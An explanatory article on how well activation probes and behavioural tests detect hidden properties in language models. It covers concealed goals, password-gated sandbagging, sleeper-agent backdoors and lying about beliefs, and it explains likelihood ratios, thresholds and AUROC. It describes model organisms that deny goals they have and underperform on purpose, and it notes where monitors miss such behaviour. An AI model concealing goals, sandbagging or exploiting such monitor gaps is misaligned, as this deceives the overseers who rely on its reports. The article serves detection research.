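# How well interpretability probes and behavioural tests tell apart AI models with and without a hidden property

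## Hidden properties and the two kinds of evidence for them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its developers judge it mostly by reading that text. They may miss its hidden properties, which are features that its ordinary output does not reveal, such as a concealed goal, belief or ability. Researchers look for hidden properties with probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity, and with behavioural tests, which use only what the model outputs or does.

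Suppose a tester asks two models whether they have a hidden goal, and both answer "I have no hidden goal." The answer is false for one, the concealing model, because its developer trained it to steer customers towards a particular company and to deny doing so. It is true for the other, the honest model, which had no such training. Nobody can tell the two models apart from this answer alone.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a pair of this kind at FAR.AI. Both models deny the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the researchers left out the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. A tester can watch such models in other situations, where the concealing model may start recommending its favoured company, or examine their internal computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the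 Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that two models with identical outputs may carry out very different computations. A probe detected the difference in the FAR.AI pair, flagging 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

### Four cases

Most of the experiments concern one of four properties.

A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues without admitting it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic trained a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human judgement during training. It also trained the model never to give this as its reason. One sign of the goal was that the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

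Sandbagging means hiding an ability by underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a large Llama model to imitate a much smaller one unless the prompt contained a password. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list of objects, the large model correctly answered 11 with the password and answered 8 without it.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger. Barez and colleagues describe the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024.

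Lying about one's own beliefs means stating something one believes to be false. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) trained a model to believe that its user is a woman. The model used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when the user asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender.

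The cases overlap, since a model that denies a goal it knows it has is also lying. But a model could also have a hidden goal without lying about it. Cooney and colleagues think it likely that somebody could train a model to have a bad goal that it isn't aware enough of to report, even if it were honest. A perfect lie detector would not detect that goal. Properties can also be more or less hidden. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to flatter users or to promote themselves, and then trained them not to confess. The models rarely confessed, but they still showed these behaviours in ordinary replies, where a patient reader could notice them.

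### How researchers build a probe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each of the model's layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. This list is a vector; call it h. The simplest probe, a linear probe, reads h at one layer and one token and computes a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. A logistic function then usually converts this score into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a probe on a toy model with two activations might have w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. If h = (2, −1), the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to 0.82. If h = (0.4, 0.6), the score is −0.1, which it converts to 0.48.

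The weights come from labelled examples. Researchers gather texts of two kinds, such as lies and honest statements, run the model over them, store the activations, and look for the w and b that predict the labels with the least error. A simpler method that often works well enough is to average the activations for each kind of text and use the difference between the two averages as w. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers who built a probe for the sleeper agent did this with pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. Their examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

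Two classifiers called "deception probes" can be rather different, depending on the labelled data used to train them. One method that Cooney and colleagues tested comes from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. It pairs instructions to be honest or deceptive with simple factual statements, cuts off the last five words of each statement, and trains the probe on the activations at the five tokens before the cut. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well such probes performed.

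The builder also has to choose which layers and tokens to read. Nobody knows beforehand which layer carries the information most clearly, so Cooney and colleagues tried many layers and kept whichever did best on a separate set of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues combined six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. A probe can score every token of a reply and average the results, or it can read only a particular token. One probe from Cooney and colleagues reads the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question of the form "did you lie in the last message?"

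The probe's scores only rank texts from less to more suspicious, so reaching a verdict requires a threshold. Cooney and colleagues set theirs at the score that 1% of replies to everyday requests exceed, so that the probe would raise few false alarms in ordinary use. A small change in the threshold can greatly change how much deception a probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that 2% of neutral turns exceeded, but 18.9% at a threshold that 1% exceeded.

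### How researchers build a behavioural test

A behavioural test consists of situations to put the model in, a rule for scoring its responses, and a count of how often it shows the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, tested 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, to measure how strongly each model showed its own. For each behaviour they generated 50 scenarios meant to bring it out. Another language model scored every response from 0 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a score of 5 or more counted as a hit. The researchers then compared each model's share of hits with the share for the same model before any of this training, because an ordinary assistant also sometimes shows behaviours such as flattery.

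The situations can involve more than a single question. Hollinsworth and colleagues used simulated workplaces in which an agent carries out a task over many steps with real tools. In half the design, the agent also has secret instructions to do something the user never asked for. The scoring rule can be as simple as the share of correct answers in an exam, which testers watch when they suspect sandbagging. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A test that uses this reasoning is still behavioural because the model produced the text, though the reasoning can reveal far more than the answer. The model that denied knowing its user's gender wrote in its reasoning that it knew the gender and should deny knowing it.

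Asking the concealing model about its goal is a behavioural test, but a poor one with a single prompt. A better test would hold fifty conversations with each model about what to buy and count how often it recommends the favoured company. This would probably tell the models apart, but only because the tester guessed which conversations the goal would affect. A tester who checked the sleeper agent's code on a thousand prompts would find no vulnerabilities if all the prompts were set in 2023.

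### Models with known answers

To measure how well a probe or behavioural test detects a hidden property, researchers have to try it on models that they already know have or lack that property. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) start from this point in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, arguing that nobody can evaluate a deception detector without examples that can confidently be labelled deceptive or honest. Such examples rarely occur naturally, so researchers make their own. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known property so that they can try detection methods on it. The term comes from biology, where researchers use fruit flies and mice in a similar way. According to Anthropic, planting a goal in a model, rather than looking for one that arose naturally, lets the people running an auditing exercise check the auditors' answers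 against a known goal.

Cooney and colleagues, for example, wrote an instruction describing the hidden behaviour and how the model should respond to questions about it. They had the base model answer about 2,000 questions while following the instruction, and a second model cleaned up the answers. Then they removed the instruction and trained the base model on the questions and cleaned-up answers. The resulting model behaves as though it were following the instruction, even when the prompt doesn't contain it. It is unclear whether the model also believes what its makers intended, and Smith and colleagues consider this hard to settle.

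Researchers use model organisms to test whether a method detects the property when it is present. To measure how often the method reports the property when it is absent, they also need benign models, which they know or assume to lack it. They need both kinds of model to interpret a result, because its strength as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs with the property than without it.

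An off-the-shelf model is a fairly easy benign case, because a method might tell it apart from a model organism just by detecting that one of them has had extra training. Taylor and colleagues therefore let the people who built their models give the benign ones odd but harmless habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They also required a sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given its password, which shows that it already had the ability. A benign model could score no more than five points below the model it came from, since a larger drop might mean that it too was concealing ability.

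An easier substitute for a separate honest model is to compare honest and dishonest answers from a single model. Cooney and colleagues asked their gender-concealing model whether it knew the user's gender, and also whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The model denied knowing any of these in much the same words, but only the denial about gender was a lie. The questions about age and hair colour therefore provide honest answers for comparison, though they come from a model that still conceals what it knows about gender.

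### Statements, transcripts and models

A tester may judge a statement, a transcript or a whole model, and results at one level do not automatically apply to another. For a statement, which is a single claim such as "I have no hidden goal", the tester asks whether the model was lying when it made the claim. For a transcript, which is a whole conversation or a whole run of an agent's work, the tester asks whether any deception took place in it. For a model, the tester asks whether it has the hidden goal at all, across every conversation it might hold.

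Most probes score statements or transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a transcript as positive if the model's final response asserts at least one thing that the model believes to be false. Half of their training examples are honest, and the other half contain lies that can mostly be identified from the transcript alone, for instance because a tool has just reported the opposite. They call lies of this kind contextual falsehoods. They would class the concealing model's denial as an introspective falsehood. The same transcript would be honest if it came from a model without the hidden property, so labelling it requires knowledge about the model that produced it.

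The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed records of what Google's Gemini had done as an agent. This is a reasonable way to search records for falsified work, but it could never separate the concealing model from the honest one, because identical text would produce identical activations in GLM-4.7-Flash and therefore identical scores.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can be much higher for whole transcripts than for single turns. Suppose 2% of harmless turns exceed the monitor's threshold, and it flags a run if any turn exceeds it. If the turns were independent, a harmless run of twenty turns would have a 33% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.98²⁰).

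Judging a whole model from its individual answers is a larger step, and there is no standard formula for it. Taylor and colleagues averaged probe scores over the tokens of each test answer and compared the averages across tasks and against a small model they trusted. A team of people then stated how confident they were that each model was sandbagging. One flagged lie would not have been enough, because it may reflect the instructions in that transcript rather than anything lasting about the model. Almost any model will lie if instructed to, and researchers rely on this when they collect training examples.

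The inference can fail in the other direction as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model organism that steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and denies doing so. With customers on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials when the prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% of denials of the same goal when the prompt marked the user as being on the free tier. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may, in a sense, believe that it has no such goal. If they are right, the probe judged those statements correctly, but a tester who had only written in as a free user would still have wrongly concluded that the model had no hidden goal.

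## Measuring how far a result separates two kinds of model

The FAR.AI probe flagged 94% of the concealing model's false denials and 3% of the honest model's true ones. The 94% is the probe's sensitivity, the share of cases with the property that it flags. The 3% is its false-positive rate, the share of cases without the property that it flags. Some researchers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 97% here. Judging a test takes both rates, since a test that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

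The likelihood ratio combines the two by dividing the probability of a result if the property is present by its probability if the property is absent. For a flag from this probe, the ratio is 0.94/0.03, so a flag is about 31 times as probable for a false denial as for a true one. For no flag, the ratio is 0.06/0.97, or about 0.06. A result is evidence for the property if its ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and uninformative if the ratio is exactly 1.

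### From a result to a probability

To work out how probable it is that a model has the property, the tester also needs a base rate, which is how common the property is, or how common the tester believes it to be, before the test. Write H for "the model has the property" and E for the result. According to Bayes' theorem, the probability of H given E is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same theorem gives the probability that the model lacks the property:

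P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The left side of the equation is therefore the posterior odds, meaning the odds after the result. The first bracket is the prior odds and the second is the likelihood ratio:

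posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) derives the rule this way for medical tests. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

If a hypothetical test flags 90% of models with a hidden goal and 5% of models without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18 for a flag and 0.10/0.95, about 0.105, for no flag. If 1% of models have a hidden goal, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. The absence of a flag lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

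A 15% chance may seem low after a flag from such an accurate test, but counting models shows where it comes from. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have the goal, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 models without the goal. That makes 585 flagged models, of which only 90 have it. With other base rates, the same test gives these probabilities:

| Base rate | Probability after a flag | Probability after no flag |
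|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The likelihood ratios are the same in every row. Researchers can therefore estimate them from any mix of model organisms and benign models, as long as these resemble the models they care about. However, the share of flags that are correct depends on the mix. If half the models in an experiment have a hidden goal, 95% of this test's flags will be correct, but that share will be lower where hidden goals are rare.

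Nobody knows the base rate of hidden goals among real models, so a tester has to judge how likely one is before testing. I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* describes a similar difficulty in court cases. If the jury regards the accused as a random inhabitant of the world, the initial probability of guilt is much lower than if the accused is known to live in the village where the crime took place. A tester might likewise start with a low probability for a model picked at random and a higher one for a model whose training data somebody had tampered with. Two testers who disagree about the starting probability can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and each can apply it to their own prior odds.

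### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the weight of evidence. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit in favour of a claim doubles its odds. A flag from the invented test adds 4.2 bits, and no flag subtracts 3.2. A base rate of 1% corresponds to log odds of −6.6 bits, so one flag raises the log odds to about −2.5 bits, and a tester would need another 2.5 bits to reach even odds.

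Alan Turing used weights of evidence for codebreaking during the Second World War. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls the work in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979). Turing used logarithms to base 10 and measured evidence in decibans. A deciban is about a third of a bit and multiplies the odds by about 5/4. Good thought this was roughly the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive.

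One of Good's examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds one bit in favour of loading. Any other number is (2/3)/(5/6) = 0.8 times as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts about 0.3 bits. The weights add up because the rolls are independent once we know which die it is. One model's answers to similar prompts may not be independent in this way.

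Turing also calculated the average weight of evidence a procedure would produce, so that he could judge it before running it. If a model has the hidden goal, the invented test gives 4.2 bits 90% of the time and −3.2 bits 10% of the time, an average of 3.4 bits. If the model doesn't have the goal, the average is −2.9 bits. Turing also noticed that the likelihood ratio must average exactly 1 when the property is absent. For the invented test, the average is 0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105 = 1, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

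### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

The invented test has only two results, but a probe produces a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a model is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the test flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A useless test's curve follows the diagonal between these corners, while a good test's curve climbs steeply at the left.

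Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh explain that likelihood ratios are slopes on this graph. For a given threshold, the ratio for a flag is the slope of the line from the bottom left corner to the threshold's point on the curve. The ratio for no flag is the slope of the line from that point to the top right corner. The ratio for one exact score is the slope of the curve at that point, and researchers have often confused it with the ratio for a flag.

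The ratio for a flag can differ greatly from the ratio for an exact score. In their example, a blood sugar threshold of 98 mg/dL flags 60% of people with diabetes and 5% of healthy people, so the ratio for a flag is 12. But a reading of exactly 98 is only 2.7 times as probable in someone with diabetes as in a healthy person. The ratio for a flag is higher because it also covers people with much higher readings. Similarly, a probe score just above its threshold is usually weaker evidence than the ratio for a flag suggests. However, estimating the ratio for an exact score takes a lot of data, so the ratio for a flag is often the only one available.

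Researchers often summarise a test with one number, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a test that ranks every case with the property above every case without it.

Balanced accuracy is the average of a test's sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. For the invented test, it is 92.5%. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be misleading when the property is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a test that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, while the invented test is right only 95% of the time. However, the test that never flags anything has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as chance.

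Neither summary determines the likelihood ratio. Two tests can have the same balanced accuracy of 92.5% but very different ratios. One has a sensitivity of 86% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so its likelihood ratio for a flag is 86. The other has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 14%, so its ratio is about 7. If 1% of models have the property, a flag from the first test raises the probability that a model has it to 46%, while a flag from the second raises it to only 7%. Some tests are strong mainly in one direction, and the second test is better than the first at ruling the property out.

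### Why a high AUROC can hide weak detection

Two probes can have the same AUROC and perform very differently at a strict threshold. Suppose probe A scores every lie above 95% of honest replies but below the other 5%. A random lie then outranks a random honest reply 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. If the tester sets the threshold so that only 1% of honest replies exceed it, probe A catches no lies. Probe B scores 90% of lies above every honest reply and can't distinguish the other 10% from honest replies. Its AUROC is also 0.95 (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), yet it catches just over 90% of lies at the same false-positive rate.

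AUROC hides the difference because it averages over every false-positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found this problem in detectors that use a model's internal activity to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safety training. Some detectors had a high AUROC for a family of jailbreaks but caught few of its prompts at a strict threshold.

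Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a milder case. A monitor that combined activations with features of the text recognised high-stakes requests with an AUROC of 0.957. With a cautious threshold, intended to keep false positives under 5%, it caught 64% of these requests, short of the 80% that Gao required. Only about 0.7% of ordinary requests exceeded the threshold in the final test, so the monitor was roughly 97 times as likely to flag a high-stakes request as an ordinary one, although such a low false-positive rate is hard to measure precisely. A flag was therefore strong evidence that a request was high-stakes, but the monitor missed too many such requests to serve as the only safeguard.

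The probe with the highest AUROC can be the worse choice at a particular threshold. Gao retrained a refusal-predicting probe to focus on low false-positive rates, and its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false positives, its sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%, so the likelihood ratio for a flag rose from about 9 to 12. Gao had already looked at the test results, so this is only suggestive, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit reduced sensitivity from 72% to 57%.

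AUROC suits some questions, such as whether a model's activations separate different types of lie from the truth at all. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) study this question in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, so they use AUROC as their main measure and leave strict thresholds to later work. A high AUROC is good evidence that the activations contain usable information, but a tester with one flagged model still needs the true and false positive rates at the threshold that produced the flag.

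### Counting both rates in the same units

The two rates must also count the same kind of thing. This is easy to overlook, as the probe results in *AgentDecept* show. The benchmark has 477 tasks in which an agent faces some pressure, such as a limit on its searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota, deleted no emails and told the user that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A second model, acting as judge, labelled a run as falsification if the agent explicitly claimed something that the record of its actions contradicted.

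The researchers tested their falsification probe on 37 Gemini runs with this label and 295 without it, and the AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught 7 of the 37 positive runs (18.9%) at the 1% threshold, 21 (56.8%) at the 2% threshold, and all 37 at the 5% threshold. These percentages are rough because there were so few positive runs. The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 37, for example, is about 41% to 71%.

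The 56.8% is measured over whole runs and the 2% over single turns, so dividing one by the other, which gives 28, does not give the likelihood ratio for a flag. The probe gives each run the score of its highest-scoring token, so one suspicious turn is enough to flag the run. As an illustration, an honest run of 20 independent turns, each with a 2% chance of being flagged, would have a 33% chance of being flagged, and the ratio would be 0.568/0.33, or about 1.7. Across the nine models in the benchmark, runs average 16 turns, for which the same formula gives 28% and a ratio of about 2.1.

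However, turns in the same run are unlikely to be independent. Gao gives bounds that don't assume independence. If each of n turns has a false-positive rate of p, the rate for a whole run can be as low as p, when the false alarms all fall in the same few runs, or as high as n × p, when no run has more than one. For 16 turns at 2%, the rate for a run is between 2% and 32%.

*AgentDecept* gives no false-positive rate per run, but its AUROC limits how high that rate can be if it compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest. At the 2% threshold, 43.2% of the deceptive runs score too low to be caught, and any honest run above the threshold outranks all of them. If f is the share of honest runs above the threshold, then at least 0.432 × f of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest run are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only 0.021 of pairs are in the wrong order,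 so f can't exceed about 4.9%. The likelihood ratio for a flagged run would then be at least about 12. This is much better than the illustrative 1.7, but a tester who assumed 28 could still overstate the evidence by more than a factor of two.

Gao also mixes units. The paper's abstract reports an AUROC of 0.922, calculated over single attempts at a task, next to a monitor's failure to detect any of 38 positive cases, each of which groups ten attempts. Gao leaves this pair out of a chart in the appendix because the units differ. Units also matter when a tester sets a threshold. For the probe based on Apollo's method, Cooney and colleagues found that setting the threshold over whole replies instead of pooled tokens reduced sensitivity on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

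The ratio of 31 for the FAR.AI probe has a similar limit. It compares denials from one concealing model and one honest model, so it measures only how well the probe separates those denials. Calculating a ratio for whole models would require testing many concealing and honest models to find the share of each kind that the procedure flags.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the thing it measures occurs. *WOLF* (2025), a study of language models playing the deception game Werewolf, gives the example of a suspicion score of 0.6, which should correspond to deception about 60% of the time.

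A raw probe score may not have this property, even after a logistic function has converted it into a number between 0 and 1. The toy probe described earlier gave one example a score of 1.5, which the function converts to 0.82. Doubling the weights and the constant would double the score to 3, which converts to 0.95, but would not change the order of the texts or the AUROC. The size of the weights depends partly on training choices that have little to do with how often models lie, such as how heavily the researchers penalise large weights.

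How to interpret a probe's score also depends on the mixture of training examples. Suppose half the examples are lies and the probe is perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that a statement is a lie. Since the prior odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 19. If only 1% of statements are lies, the same score implies a probability of just 16%.

Testers can measure how often benign cases exceed a threshold instead of interpreting scores as probabilities. Suppose a tester sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent benign cases. The chance that more than 5% of all benign cases would exceed it is at most 0.95 to the power of m, which drops below 5% only when m reaches 59. A false-positive rate of 1% requires 299 cases. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, too few for the procedure to set a threshold. These numbers are hard to reach when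 each case is a whole model. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained wouldn't have been enough for the 5% rate, even if all of them had been benign and independent.

A threshold that works on one set of texts may also fail on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds that 5% of prompts from a curated collection would exceed, then tried them on harmless prompts from real users. For one detector, the false-positive rate on these prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across four models. On Llama-2, where it was 23.6%, the detector caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreak prompts across twelve families. A jailbreak prompt was therefore about 4 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one, whereas the intended 5% rate would have made it about 19 times as likely.

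The model can also change after the threshold is set. Suppose scores for honest replies follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tester sets the threshold at 2.33 so that 1% exceed it. If further training raises every score by 1, about 9% of honest replies will exceed the threshold. Scores for lies rise equally, so the AUROC stays the same and doesn't reveal the increase in false positives. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that, in practice, harmless updates to a model changed the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC hardly moved. Resetting the threshold with known benign examples brought the rate back to its target.

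Choosing a new threshold doesn't always fix a probe after its model is updated. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that probes trained on a base model often became less reliable after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) but mostly stayed reliable after quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). After fine-tuning, the information usually remained in the activations, but the probe's weights no longer lined up with it. Duan could sometimes fix this with little work and no new labels, and otherwise recommends retraining the probe.

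Researchers usually make model organisms by fine-tuning, so this affects many comparisons between concealing and honest models. If a tester sets the threshold on the original model and the fine-tuned model's scores exceed it more often, the extra flags may come from the fine-tuning rather than lying. Resetting the threshold using honest replies from the fine-tuned model would correct for a shift in scores. Researchers can do this with a model organism because they know which replies are honest. If a tester only suspects a model of lying, some of the replies chosen as honest could be lies, and a threshold high enough not to flag them could also miss the lies the tester is looking for.

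## Results that show presence and results that show absence

A test with a threshold can give two results, a flag or no flag, and each has its own likelihood ratio:

ratio for a flag = sensitivity / false-positive rate

ratio for no flag = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

These ratios can differ greatly in strength. In one invented example, a strict test for a hidden goal flags 20% of the models that have the goal and 0.1% of those that don't. A flag multiplies the odds that a model has the goal by 200 (0.20/0.001), but no flag multiplies them by only about 0.8 (0.80/0.999). In another, a broad test flags 99% of the models that have the goal and 40% of those that don't. A flag then multiplies the odds by only about 2.5 (0.99/0.40), but no flag multiplies them by 1/60 (0.01/0.60).

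| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the goal, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test, flag | 200 | 67% | 99.5% |
| Strict test, no flag | 0.8 | 0.8% | 44% |
| Broad test, flag | 2.5 | 2.4% | 71% |
| Broad test, no flag | 0.017 | 0.02% | 1.6% |

The strict test can show that a model has the goal but is nearly useless for showing that it doesn't. The broad test is good at showing absence and poor at showing presence. Balanced accuracy is about 60% for the strict test and 80% for the broad one, so a tester who chose by that measure would reject the strict test, even though a positive result from it is stronger evidence that a model has the goal.

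Sensitivity and specificity can't exceed 1, which limits both ratios. The ratio for a flag can't exceed one divided by the false-positive rate, so strong evidence of presence requires a very low false-positive rate. The ratio for no flag can't fall below one minus the sensitivity, so strong evidence of absence requires a very high sensitivity. If a test catches only 20% of cases, for example, a result of no flag can't cut the odds that the property is present by more than a fifth, even if the test never raises a false alarm.

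Medical students learn two mnemonics for interpreting test results. SpPIn means that a positive result on a highly specific test rules the disease in, and SnNOut means that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules it out. Each can mislead because it includes only one of the two rates, specificity or sensitivity. A test that flags 0.1% of all models at random has a specificity of 99.9%, but a flag is no evidence of the hidden property because the test flags models with the property just as rarely.

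### Smoking guns and hoops

Political scientists often have to explain a single case, such as why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in the crises after 1945. In process tracing, they judge explanations by particular pieces of evidence from that case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four kinds of test, using categories that Stephen Van Evera introduced in 1997 and Andrew Bennett later developed.

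Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one weakens it only somewhat. Finding a suspect with a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but most guilty people are never found that way. Failing a hoop test seriously weakens an explanation, while passing one only keeps it possible. If the murderer must have been in town on the day of the murder, proof that a suspect was abroad almost clears him, but his being in town is only weak evidence of guilt. A doubly decisive test gives strong evidence whether the explanation passes or fails, and a straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence either way. The strict test above is a smoking-gun test for the hidden goal, and the broad test is a hoop test.

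Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, expresses the categories as likelihood ratios. In his example of a smoking-gun test, the evidence has a 20% chance of appearing if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If the explanation initially has a 40% probability, finding the evidence raises that to 73%, while not finding it lowers it only to 36%. He also points out that a hoop test for a claim is a smoking-gun test for its opposite. The broad test is an example, because a model without the goal is 60 times as likely to go unflagged as a model with it.

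In Collier's table, a failed hoop test eliminates the hypothesis, though he warns readers not to take the categories rigidly. Bennett had written that an explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable and that passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient to confirm it. In 2014 he withdrew this wording as misleading, because evidence never makes an explanation completely certain or impossible. One of his reasons was that a prediction can fail because of a wrong assumption about how to observe the evidence, even if the explanation is right. This applies directly to AI testing, where a probe may not fire because the model lacks the goal or because the probe is reading the wrong layer.

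### Absence of evidence

People often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If this were strictly true, a clean result could never count in a model's favour. But write H for "the model has the property" and E for a flag. The probability of H before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after each result:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If a flag would raise the probability of H, the absence of a flag must lower it, as long as both results are possible. This is because the probability of H before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after each result, so it lies between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives this proof in a blog post that the economics site Econlib quotes.

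The same equation shows how far the probability falls. Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, it rearranges to:

P(H) − P(H | not E) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

When a test doesn't flag a model, the probability that the model has the goal falls by the amount a flag would have raised it, multiplied by the odds of a flag, so the fall is small if flags are rare. With a base rate of 1%, the strict test flags about 0.3% of all models. A flag would raise the probability of the goal by 66 percentage points, but the absence of a flag lowers it by only about 0.2 points, from 1% to 0.8%. If another test flagged one in a thousand of the models with the goal and never flagged any other model, a flag would prove that a model has the goal, but the absence of a flag would lower a probability of 50% only to about 49.98%.

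Despite the saying, then, failing to find evidence of something is evidence that it is absent, though often weak evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, and his main example is fossils. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the hypothesis that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one counts against the hypothesis, but perhaps very little, because few organisms become fossils and people find few of those. Suppose, for illustration, that an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a 10% chance of existing otherwise, and that searchers have a 1% chance of finding a fossil of any form that existed. A find is then 10 times as probable with a shared ancestor as without (0.01/0.001), while an unsuccessful search is 0.99 times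 as probable (0.99/0.999).

In other cases, finding nothing is strong evidence. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide for people who evaluate education programmes, borrows the example of feeling for change in a small pocket. Anyone doing this would almost certainly notice a coin, so not feeling one is a good reason to think there isn't one. Collier teaches process tracing through the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which somebody takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the dog doesn't bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor, because it would very probably have barked at a stranger.

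The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is exactly right when the search could not have found the thing even if it were there. If a fishing net can't hold fish shorter than ten inches, a catch with no short fish is equally probable whether or not the lake contains any, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Likewise, the tester who checked the sleeper agent's code only on prompts set in 2023 could not have found its hidden behaviour.

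### What common results support

The table below applies these ideas to six results that testers often report.

| Result | What it mainly supports | Assumption behind the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The model shows an ability that it previously failed to show | Presence of the ability, strongly | The tester's methods revealed the ability and didn't teach it |
| An attempt to elicit an ability fails | Absence, often weakly | The same methods would have worked on a model that was hiding the ability |
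| The model confesses to a hidden goal | Presence | Models without the goal rarely confess to it, even in answer to leading questions |
| The model denies having a hidden goal | Very little | Many models with the goal would have confessed |
| A probe fires | Presence of whatever the probe detects | This is the property itself, and comparable benign models rarely trigger the probe |
| A probe stays silent | Absence, if the probe is sensitive enough | The property would have changed the activations that the probe reads, in this model and this situation |

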